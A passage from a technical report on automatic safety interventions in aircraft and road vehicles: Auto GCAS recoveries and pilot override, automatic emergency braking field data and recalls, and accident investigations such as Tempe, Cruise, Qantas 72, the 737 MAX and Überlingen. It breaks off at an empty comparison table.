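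One pilot predicted that a single false pull-up would lead pilots to switch the system off. This is only one opinion, but it fits the history of the earlier warning systems. Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it could avoid false alarms. These pilots had seen the system work in tests, so pilots in ordinary squadrons might be less forgiving after an unexplained recovery.

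### How pilots lost part of their override

Pilots insisted on having final authority over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override Auto GCAS completely during a recovery. Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director, writes in *Ground Collision Avoidance System* that the team changed its mind because, in tests over all kinds of terrain, even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below the minimum altitude. An override lasting 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of additional feet.

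This often-repeated figure appears to come from Skoog's interview. NLR, the Dutch aerospace institute, prints the same passage in a list of potential aviation hazards, but it cites the interview's web page, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. The figure is still plausible, because an aircraft descending at 900 feet per second loses 270 feet in 0.3 seconds, and a wrong input also undoes part of the roll or pull-up.

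The lost height matters because the system activates so late. If it begins a recovery with 0.25 seconds available, a mistake that loses 0.3 seconds exceeds the margin. Late activation spares pilots unnecessary interruptions, but it also leaves them little room to interfere once a recovery has begun.

The team, which had also consulted F-22 test pilots, prevented the pilot from controlling roll and yaw (turning the nose left or right) during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder than the system, within the aircraft's limits, and could cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. This makes a disoriented pilot less likely to spoil a recovery by reflex, but a pilot who wrongly believes the recovery is a mistake can still cancel it.

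A pilot who pulls up harder than the system does usually adds to the protection. Burns says the first pilot saved by Auto GCAS pulled 7 g and recovered at 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the system alone would have. Elsewhere in the same article, Burns puts the recovery at just over 500 feet, so the exact benefit is uncertain.

The system that entered service still lets the pilot cancel a recovery at any time, according to Fabara. SpaceDaily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* says that the system "locks the pilot controls", but omits that the pilot can cancel the recovery or pull harder. Neither Fabara nor Skoog reports how often pilots cancel recoveries, or how many of the cancelled recoveries were correct.

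Pilots can also start a recovery by hand. Engineers added this function for pilots who realise they are disoriented but cannot tell which way is up.

The same division of control could suit a remotely driven robot. During an emergency stop, the operator could brake harder but not steer, and would need a separate, deliberate action to cancel the stop.

### Counting the lives and aircraft saved

Published counts of saves differ mainly because they come from different dates and include different aircraft.

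| Count | Aircraft saved | People saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not given | 4 |
| After a save in July 2020 | 10 | 11 |
| 2022, with F-22s apparently included among the people | 11 F-16s, plus one or three F-22s | 15 |
| Latest official count for the F-16, undated | 11 | 12 |
| Latest manufacturer's count for the F-16 | 12 | 13 |

The 2016 figure comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine and the 2020 figure from AFRL. The latest official count we found is on AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page. The higher count comes from a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells it, so its figure is not independent.

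The 2022 count shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as a save. In *Software Saves Lives*, Cremedas describes three F-22 recoveries between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. The Safety Center's total of 15 people would match AFRL's count of 12 F-16 pilots plus three F-22 pilots. According to Burns, the F-22's version of the system uses a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain.

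The evidence that the system saved a pilot is most convincing when the pilot was unconscious. The first pilot counted as saved was attacking a ground target and was alert enough to pull 7 g once the recovery began. Without the system, he might have started to pull up a moment later, though that may have been too late. Recorded flight data can show how close the aircraft was to the last point at which it could recover, but not whether the pilot was about to pull up.

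The number of saves is plausible given the earlier accident record. Fabara reports that the Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents of this kind between 1992 and 2004, or 2.6 a year. Eleven saves from late 2014 to 2022 is about 1.4 a year. A save rate far above the old accident rate would have suggested that many of the recoveries were unnecessary. But the comparison is rough, because the number of aircraft and the way they flew may have changed.

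The total number of saves will also grow because more aircraft have the system, so a higher total could reflect more flying rather than better decisions. AFRL says that the F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it on two more aircraft types.

### False and missed recoveries behind the count

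A count of saves does not include false recoveries. Auto GCAS is required to record data on each activation, so the Air Force should have much of the information it needs to estimate a false-recovery rate. To interpret that rate, it would also need the hours flown with the system on.

If the roughly 640 F-16s that the Air Force planned to equip each flew 200 hours a year (an invented figure), 1.4 saves a year would equal one save in roughly 90,000 flight hours. One false recovery in 10,000 hours might seem very rare to an individual pilot, but at that rate the fleet would have about nine false recoveries for every save. The published total of saves doesn't show how many false recoveries occurred, if any.

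Flight tests are too short to show whether false recoveries are rarer than saves. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series lasted 141 hours and included about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Even if all 141 hours had been ordinary flying without a false recovery, the rule of three would show only that false recoveries occur less than about once in 47 hours. Confirming that they are rarer than saves in the invented fleet would take about 280,000 hours without one. Research on alternative designs has paid too little attention to false recoveries, according to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025).

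Estimating how often the system misses a needed recovery requires data on crashes as well as saves. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* claims that the rate of fatal F-16 ground collisions has fallen to zero since the system was installed. If this means that the system handled 12 real emergencies and missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing at the same confidence level that it misses no more than 2 per cent would take about 150 emergencies without a miss.

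AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues refer to its "98% reliability". Lyons and colleagues say the developers designed it to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical incidents. The figure is therefore a design estimate based on past accidents, and there have been far too few saves in service to confirm it. A crash with the system switched off would not count against its detection rate, but it would matter greatly in judging whether the off switch makes pilots safer.

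The system may also change how pilots fly. Before a recovery, two arrow-shaped symbols on the pilot's display move towards each other. In the 1998 version, they appeared about five seconds before the recovery. A pilot who sees them and pulls up in time may avoid a crash without adding to the count of saves. But Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the symbols to fly closer to the ground, or take more risks because they expect the system to rescue them. An F-35 test commander quoted by AFRL also warned pilots not to use the system "as a crutch". If pilots relied on the system in these ways, some of the saves would be from dangers they would otherwise have avoided.

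## Field data from automatic emergency braking in road vehicles

Auto GCAS has saved about a dozen F-16 pilots, too few to measure its error rates. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car or truck when it predicts a collision, is in millions of vehicles, so researchers can compare their crashes with those of similar vehicles without AEB. These comparisons give good estimates of how many crashes AEB prevents, but it is much less certain how often AEB brakes for no reason.

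### How a shadow or a bridge can set off the brakes

AEB estimates the time to collision by dividing the distance to the object ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind another travelling at 10, has 3 seconds if neither changes speed. The system also has to allow for the time it takes to brake. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the gap shrinks by 6.25 metres before the two speeds match, so braking must start at least about 0.6 seconds before the predicted impact. If the car ahead is stationary, braking must start at least 1.25 seconds before.

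Like the collision warnings that Kass studied, this calculation leaves out what the driver is about to do, such as overtaking.

Sensors can also report an obstacle that isn't there. Radar measures distance and speed well, but cameras are much better at recognising what an object is. An engineer at the supplier ZF told Heavy Duty Trucking that when a radar reacts to an overhead sign, the camera usually does not confirm the threat, so no alert follows. A bridge is also a large stationary object, and the software may place it in the lane if the radar measures height poorly. Shadows are more likely to mislead cameras than radar. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that truck drivers have told NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, about false braking triggered by shadows.

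A misaligned radar detects a real vehicle but places it in the wrong lane. An error of 2 degrees shifts an object 100 metres ahead by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. Requiring confirmation from a camera doesn't necessarily help, since the camera also shows a vehicle. This requirement also makes missed interventions more likely, as it does whenever two monitors must both raise the alarm.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

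The largest recent estimate comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data for analysis by an outside organisation, MITRE. MITRE matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

| Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
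|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| The same, with a moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| The same, with a serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| The same, with a serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

The last two rows cover AEB designed to detect pedestrians, and they are a reason not to apply the headline figure to robots that work among people. In its publicity, MITRE claims "up to 60%" fewer rear-end injury crashes. The nearest estimate in the report is 58.5 per cent, for moderate or worse injuries in vehicles from model years 2021 to 2023.

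Police reports do not show how far each car had been driven, so PARTS used the number of crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a substitute. A car that covers more miles should be hit from behind more often, whether or not it has AEB. If cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with AEB do so 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49 per cent. PARTS also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

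If a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the method counts the crash as a sign of extra driving, which makes AEB look more effective than it is. This bias is probably small. If false braking raised the number of crashes in which a car is hit from behind by 2 per cent, a true reduction of 48 per cent would appear as 49 per cent. PARTS supports its method by citing comparisons based on actual mileage.

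A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that pickup trucks with automatic emergency braking had 43 per cent fewer rear-end crashes per registered vehicle per year than those without it, Auto Dealer Today reports. This measure doesn't account for mileage, which may differ between the two groups.

Other biases could raise or lower the PARTS estimate. Newer cars have fewer crashes for many reasons, which could inflate the benefit, so PARTS subtracted an allowance for this from model year 2020 onwards. Careful drivers may also be more likely to buy AEB, and police reports contain little about driving style. PARTS counted a car as equipped even if its driver had switched AEB off, which would lower the estimate. If 6 per cent of the systems were off, as in the dealership check described earlier, the reduction among cars with AEB switched on would be about 52 per cent.

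Every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit came from drivers braking when they heard it. In large trucks, the warning may account for most of the reduction in crashes. Systems that brake and systems that only warn each prevent around 40 per cent of rear-end crashes, according to IIHS's comments in Heavy Duty Trucking. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* reports that trucks with either system that still crashed lost more than half their speed between the warning or braking and the impact, which removes more than three-quarters of their kinetic energy.

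AEB still misses some kinds of danger. Automotive Fleet reports that the motoring organisation AAA tested four model-year 2026 cars at a junction. The cars avoided collisions in the standard scenarios, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

### A truck study that judged each activation

Measuring how often AEB brakes needlessly requires examining individual interventions. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) did this for 150 trucks making ordinary deliveries in the United States. Over a year, recorders in the cabs filmed the road and the driver's face and logged data from the vehicle. Each truck had one of two makes of AEB, which the researchers call A and B without saying which is which.

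Trained reviewers watched the video of all 264 automatic brakings. They first looked for a safety-critical event, meaning a crash, a near-crash or another conflict that required evasive action. If there was none, they classified the braking as "advisory" if the radar had been tracking a valid object, and as false if it had been tracking an invalid object or one in another lane.

| | System A | System B |
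|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving | 38,605 | 11,758 |
| Automatic brakings | 234 | 30 |
| With a safety-critical event | 31% | 60% |
| Advisory | 68% | 13% |
| False | 0.4% (1 case) | 27% (8 cases) |
| Hours of driving per false braking | 38,605 | 1,470 |
| Hours of driving per advisory or false braking | about 240 | about 980 |

The definition of a false intervention at the start of this report includes cases where the object is real but the truck would have come to no harm, so it covers the advisory cases as well as the researchers' "false" category. By that definition, system A did worse, braking needlessly about four times as often per hour. It does far better if only the researchers' "false" category is counted. Advisory alerts and brakings usually followed something the truck's own driver did, such as passing or changing lanes.

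Both rankings are uncertain. One driver accounted for 64 of system A's 234 brakings. With only one false braking in the narrow sense, the true rate could be as high as one in about 7,000 hours. Some advisory brakings may have been useful, if slowing the truck early kept a conflict from developing. The reviewers saw only what happened with the braking, so they could not tell what would have happened without it.

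The nine false brakings were mild. System A's lasted 0.1 seconds and did not measurably slow the truck. System B's lasted 0.29 seconds on average, and the truck lost about 3 miles per hour, but in some of them the driver was braking too. Useful and advisory brakings lasted between 0.8 and 1.9 seconds on average. Drivers who responded to an automatic braking with the pedal took an average of 0.52 seconds to do so, so a typical false braking ended before a driver could have overridden it.

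The trucks also had an alert for stationary objects, which warned the driver but did not brake. Of these alerts, 97 to 98 per cent were false, often because the system had detected overhead structures or objects beside a bend. Drivers with system A got a false alert about every four and a half hours, though a few drivers raised that average. Later truck systems can brake for stationary objects, which would have been intolerable with so many false detections. Current trucks have better sensors and brake for more things, so the old results cannot simply be applied to them.

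The study could not measure missed interventions, because the reviewers looked only at moments when a system had reacted. The trucks had no rear-end crash of the relevant kind in over 3 million miles. That record may be partly due to the drivers, who were already looking at the road ahead in 97 per cent of the brakings that accompanied a safety-critical event.

NHTSA has since run a second field study with newer systems. *NHTSA Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Research* (Svenson, 2025) covers 117 trucks and 31,713 hours of driving. It reports 236,665 forward-collision activations but does not separate true activations from false ones.

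### Recalls and official inquiries

Modern systems do brake falsely, as recent recalls and inquiries in the United States make clear.

| Case | Vehicles | Reports | Reported crashes | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai recall, May 2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | 4 people |
| Paccar recall, November 2026 | Over 6,000 | 8 | Not given | None |
| Freightliner and Western Star inquiry, October 2025 | About 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 reports |
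| Tesla inquiry, closed June 2026 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | None |

The front camera software in the recalled Hyundais was too sensitive to nearby objects and braked earlier than drivers expected, according to TFLcar. FOX Business reports in *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* that in all four crashes, a vehicle following closely ran into the back of the Hyundai. The remedy is new software that brakes later, which should reduce false interventions but also leaves less room to brake when the danger is real.

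In Paccar's trucks, the radar software failed to save the radar's mounting position and went back to a default setting, so it could treat a slow or stationary object in the left lane as being in the truck's path. Land Line reports that Paccar estimates 0.1 per cent of the recalled trucks have the fault. That would be about six trucks, but Paccar had received eight reports. Some trucks may have been reported more than once, or the estimate may be too low.

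NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes the inquiry into Freightliner and Western Star trucks, which the regulator upgraded to an engineering analysis in October 2025. The manufacturer, Daimler Truck, says most false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 miles per hour. One of the 347 reports involves a death, although the form also lists the number of deaths as zero. Three generations of Daimler's own AEB failed at similar rates, while another make of AEB fitted to the same models had a much lower claim rate. This comparison is more informative than the totals because the trucks and the people who might complain were similar.

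The Tesla inquiry covered unexpected braking in general and began with a review of complaints about driver assistance, so AEB may not have caused all of the incidents. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) dates the inquiry's closure to 29 June 2026. According to The BRAKE Report, a trade publication, the regulator counted 45 incidents in 2024 and three in 2026 before the closure. The publication also says the regulator saw no sign that the braking tended to cause collisions or make cars leave their lanes. Better software could explain the fall in incidents, but owners may also have grown used to the braking or stopped complaining.

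### Why complaints give no false-alarm rate

The number of complaints depends heavily on who collects them. For the Teslas, NHTSA received 1,182 and the manufacturer 25,731, about 22 times as many. For the Daimler trucks, NHTSA received 32 and the manufacturer 345. The inquiry into the trucks had started with 18 complaints, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking*.

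Publicity probably affects the number of complaints too. Complaints about the Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 when the inquiry opened in February 2022, according to The BRAKE Report, while NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) gives the second figure as 354. More likely, drivers heard that others had the same problem, since the cars can hardly have become three times worse in seven weeks.

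Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the hours driven with AEB switched on. If the recalled Hyundais had been on the road for nine months on average, at 300 hours a year, they were driven for about 95 million hours in total. The 376 reports would then amount to one per 250,000 hours, which is the true rate of false braking if drivers reported every case. If they reported only 4 per cent of cases, the same number of reports would imply a true rate of one in 10,000 hours.

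Drivers don't report every false braking. A driver whose car is hit from behind has a strong reason to complain, but one whose truck hesitates for a tenth of a second may not notice. Drivers will also report some correct interventions as false, because a driver who missed the danger may believe there was none. Complaints therefore aren't a reliable basis for calculating how often false braking leads to a crash either. The Hyundai figures give one crash per 94 reported false brakings and the truck figures one per 14, but both probably overstate the danger of a typical false braking.

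### Comparing the crashes prevented and caused

In the PARTS data, cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead in 8,375 crashes that caused a moderate or worse injury. If AEB reduced such crashes by 55.3 per cent, these cars would have had about 18,700 without it, so it prevented roughly 10,400. Hyundai's four alleged injuries are far fewer, but they come from a few models over 18 months and include only what people reported.

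False braking would have to cause about a third more crashes from behind to cancel AEB's benefit. In the earlier example, cars without AEB hit other vehicles 100 times and are hit from behind 100 times, for a total of 200 crashes. With AEB, the first number is 51 per cent of the second, so the total would still be about 200 if the cars hit other vehicles 68 times and were hit from behind 132 times. An increase that large in crashes from behind should be noticeable when researchers compare crashes per mile, so AEB in cars almost certainly prevents more rear-end crashes than it causes.

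The balance may differ for trucks, because a car that hits a heavy truck from behind may suffer far more damage than the truck does. There is no published count of the crashes that AEB prevented in the Daimler trucks under investigation. The outcome also depends on whether the vehicle behind has AEB. CollisionWeek reports that IIHS found AEB reduces crashes at junctions with red-light cameras, where drivers ahead tend to brake suddenly. One vehicle's false braking should therefore cause fewer collisions as more vehicles have AEB.

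TRL, a British transport research organisation, estimated that AEB on buses could prevent up to about 25 per cent of pedestrian deaths. But when a city bus brakes suddenly, standing passengers may fall and be injured even if there is no collision. Almost all of this added risk comes from false interventions, because real emergencies are rare. Designers of robots that carry people or tall loads must also weigh the collisions that braking prevents against the harm that false braking causes.

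### What vehicles would have to record

Manufacturers could measure false interventions directly if vehicles recorded more data. Vehicles would need to record the time and distance driven with AEB switched on and every intervention, including those too short for a driver to notice. For each intervention, reviewers need the camera images, the objects the radar tracked, the estimated time to collision, and the speed, steering and pedal positions. Grove and colleagues used data from the 20 seconds before the event and up to 10 seconds after it. Reviewers also need the software version, because an update can suddenly change the rate of false interventions.

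Engineers could also use the original sensor data to simulate the scene without the braking, which would help with the advisory cases. To estimate harm, they would need the distance to the vehicle behind. To identify missed interventions, they would need recordings of hard braking, swerves and impacts when AEB did not intervene.

People can review a few hundred braking events by hand, but the trucks that Grove and colleagues studied produced 885,000 alerts and other activations in a year, too many to review that way. According to Svenson, NHTSA is developing a prototype recorder for trucks that would help sort driving data into scenarios and calculate performance measures.

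### Needless stops by driverless cars

A driverless car can brake needlessly even if its safety monitor works perfectly, because the program that drives it may mistake a harmless object for a danger. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, found in a study that driverless cars brake abruptly for no reason, which she calls phantom braking. She told Land Line magazine that the pattern worries her most in trucks. The article gives no rate for these stops and includes no reply from the companies that operate the cars, which might not consider the stops needless.

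IIHS announced in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars have crash rates 68 per cent lower than those of human drivers, though it also called for a better system of tracking safety as the technology spreads. This does not refute Cummings, because needless braking can be frequent without causing many crashes. If a car brakes needlessly once every 1,000 miles and one in 10,000 of those stops leads to a collision, the result is one collision every 10 million miles. That would barely affect the overall crash rate, even though passengers and following drivers would experience the stops regularly.

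Settling the dispute would require an independently reviewed count of abrupt stops per mile and a count of how often other vehicles hit the car from behind. Complaints are an even poorer guide than for ordinary cars, because nobody in a driverless car is watching the road in order to drive. There is also no driver to end a needless stop by accelerating. Operators can reduce needless stops by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes, but the car may then brake too late to avoid hitting a person, as happened in the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

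## Accident investigations in which a monitor was wrong, disabled or overruled

### A braking delay against false alarms (Tempe, 2018)

In March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had programmed a one-second delay into the software's emergency braking to keep the car from braking hard for dangers that did not exist. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could have served as an independent monitor, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

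The vehicle's sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, according to the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
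| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ended; sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |

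Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the woman was moving across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a marked crosswalk, although Uber's operators occasionally encountered such crossings and their training covered them.

The software delayed braking for one second when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than the software allowed. During that second, it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over, but it did not alert the operator. It would then brake as hard as allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

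Removing the delay might not have saved her. The car was roughly 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at a full 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour, but the limit on how quickly braking could increase would have kept it at around 30 miles per hour or more. Late recognition and the limits on braking mattered at least as much as the delay.

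Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) had no such limits. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. AEB began braking 1.4 seconds before the predicted impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 variations, the simulated car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research also staged the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

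Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking (AEB) because the AEB radar used the same frequencies as the radar in Uber's self-driving system, and because the car's brake controller had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems.

The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who could take over at any time by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and could have prevented the crash. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched the in-car recordings of the operator.

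The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are expected, but criticised Uber for also banning braking when it could only make a crash less severe. Uber later phased out the delay, lifted the ban, moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking could stay on, and brought back the second operator.

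Uber had some reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian (San Francisco, 2023)

In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then drove on, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres).

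Another car had hit the woman first and thrown her into the taxi's path. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the taxi could not have predicted this. The taxi's sensors detected the first collision, and it slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.

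Fortune (2024) reports that the software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began pulling over, its fallback response, while the woman was pinned between the wheels. Exponent traced this to the software failing to detect where she was, misidentifying which part of the car had hit her, and getting the car's own position wrong.

Pulling over makes sense after a side impact, because a car that stays in its lane may cause a second crash, but the car must not move if a person is underneath it. A latched stop would have kept it in place until someone had checked, but it would also block traffic after every minor collision. Warehouse robots that restart automatically carry the same risk of moving while someone is trapped.

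The taxi had no driver on board to keep it still. At walking pace, it would have covered the 20 feet in about four seconds, so even a remote operator who was already watching would have had little time to intervene.

The evidence is less independent than in Tempe, because Cruise chose and paid the investigators. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed how Cruise dealt with regulators, had both Cruise and GM as clients. The firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

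Regulators also depended on Cruise for the facts. Cruise at first told some of them only that the taxi had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents that Fortune cites. That account left out that the taxi then moved again and dragged her, so the stop would have looked like a correct, if late, intervention. Cruise says that California suspended its driverless permits partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning.

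### One faulty unit among three (Qantas Flight 72, 2008)

In October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet, throwing people against the ceiling and injuring at least 119 of the 315 on board, 12 of them seriously. Flight-envelope protection, software that keeps an aircraft out of conditions such as a stall, commanded the drop even though the aircraft was not close to stalling. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

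*In-flight upset* (2011), by Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB, traces the command to one of three units that measured this angle, airspeed and other values. The unit had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because its processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit marked the false angles as valid and sent the crew no relevant fault message.

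The flight computers compared all three units. If the angle from the first or second unit differed strongly from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for single spikes, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. Comparing three sensors did not help in this case, even though two were working properly, because the error was in how the computers handled the disagreement.

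The false command lasted less than two seconds, so the pilots had no time to prevent it. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and a second command almost three minutes later made it drop another 400 feet. The pilots recovered both times and landed at the nearest suitable airport, 50 minutes after the first drop.

The spikes began two minutes before the first drop, and the crew could in principle have ended them by switching off the faulty unit. But the crew were receiving numerous warnings, most of them false, and had no procedure for this fault. Airbus later wrote one and redesigned the software.

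The ATSB praised the crew's response and attributed the accident to a rare hardware fault combined with a software flaw. Airbus had checked the software through peer review, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in the early 1990s, but none revealed the flaw.

### Repeated commands from one sensor (737 MAX, 2018 and 2019)

In October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX fought a similar fault for much longer after taking off from Jakarta. A misaligned sensor reported that the nose was pointing too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

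Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, explains that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high. It was not designed as a safety monitor, but it resembled one in that it reacted to a measured condition by moving the aircraft's tail without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on just one sensor, so when that sensor gave a false reading, it had no other reading to compare it with.

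The pilots could counter each MCAS command with switches on the control column, or cut power to the motor that moved the tail. They had to recognise what was wrong before cutting the power, and Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) reports that multiple alerts also overwhelmed the crew.

In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again acted on a false reading from one sensor, killing all 157 people on board. By then, pilots knew about MCAS. Cutting the power to the tail's motor stopped MCAS, as designed, but the crew could not move the tail with the hand wheel to undo what MCAS had already done. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

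Bellamy (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed 89 findings on the Lion Air crash and named no single cause. They criticised the design of MCAS, the certification of the aircraft, the pilots' training and the airline's reporting of faults. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the American aviation regulator, put more weight on the design, telling the Los Angeles Times (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019) that the findings confirmed Boeing had failed to ensure that the aircraft was safe.

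Boeing says that MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the tail further than pilots can counteract with the control column. Requiring agreement means that one broken sensor disables MCAS. That is acceptable for a handling aid, but the same rule would be riskier for a robot's person detection.

### A controller and a collision-avoidance system in conflict (Überlingen, 2002)

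In July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev passenger jet collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns of nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The two units coordinate their first instructions so that the aircraft move apart. TCAS does not fly the aircraft, so its instructions take effect only if the pilots follow them.

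*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's aircraft accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the collision of a Tupolev and a Boeing that were both flying at 36,000 feet. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, warned both crews of traffic 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. As they began to do so, TCAS issued a command to climb to them and a command to descend to the Boeing's crew.

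The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS instruction to descend. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, and they continued to descend. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions, because the system did not transmit them to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision.

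The collision would probably not have happened if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so the Boeing would have passed well above it if it had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, taking about five seconds to react and then climbing or descending at the 1,500 feet per minute it first called for, the aircraft would have passed about 1,500 feet apart.

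TCAS could also reverse its instructions, but not in this situation. A reversal required, among other conditions, that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending together. The designers had added the conditions because frequent reversals would have made pilots trust the system less, but here, as in Tempe, a precaution against unnecessary interventions blocked one that was needed.

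The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual collision warning on his radar screen without his knowledge. That warning would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A warning tone sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

BFU found that the immediate causes were the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS instruction. It also blamed contradictory rules. International procedures let pilots use their own judgement in a conflict, and the Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The Boeing's operator had based its training on American guidance that clearly explained how to respond to TCAS. BFU accepted that pilots should have the final say in principle,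 but argued that they have no better basis for a decision than TCAS does.

In 2011, two aircraft near Bern passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. Swiss investigators found that one crew had at first followed its collision-avoidance system (TCAS), then switched to the controller's instructions (Aviation Herald, reposted by Squawk7777, 2013).

### Where the accidents point in opposite directions

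The accidents do not support a general rule that people should have more power to override a monitor, or less.

| Accident | Software's decision | Time in which a person could have acted | Change that the accident supports |
|---|---|---|---|
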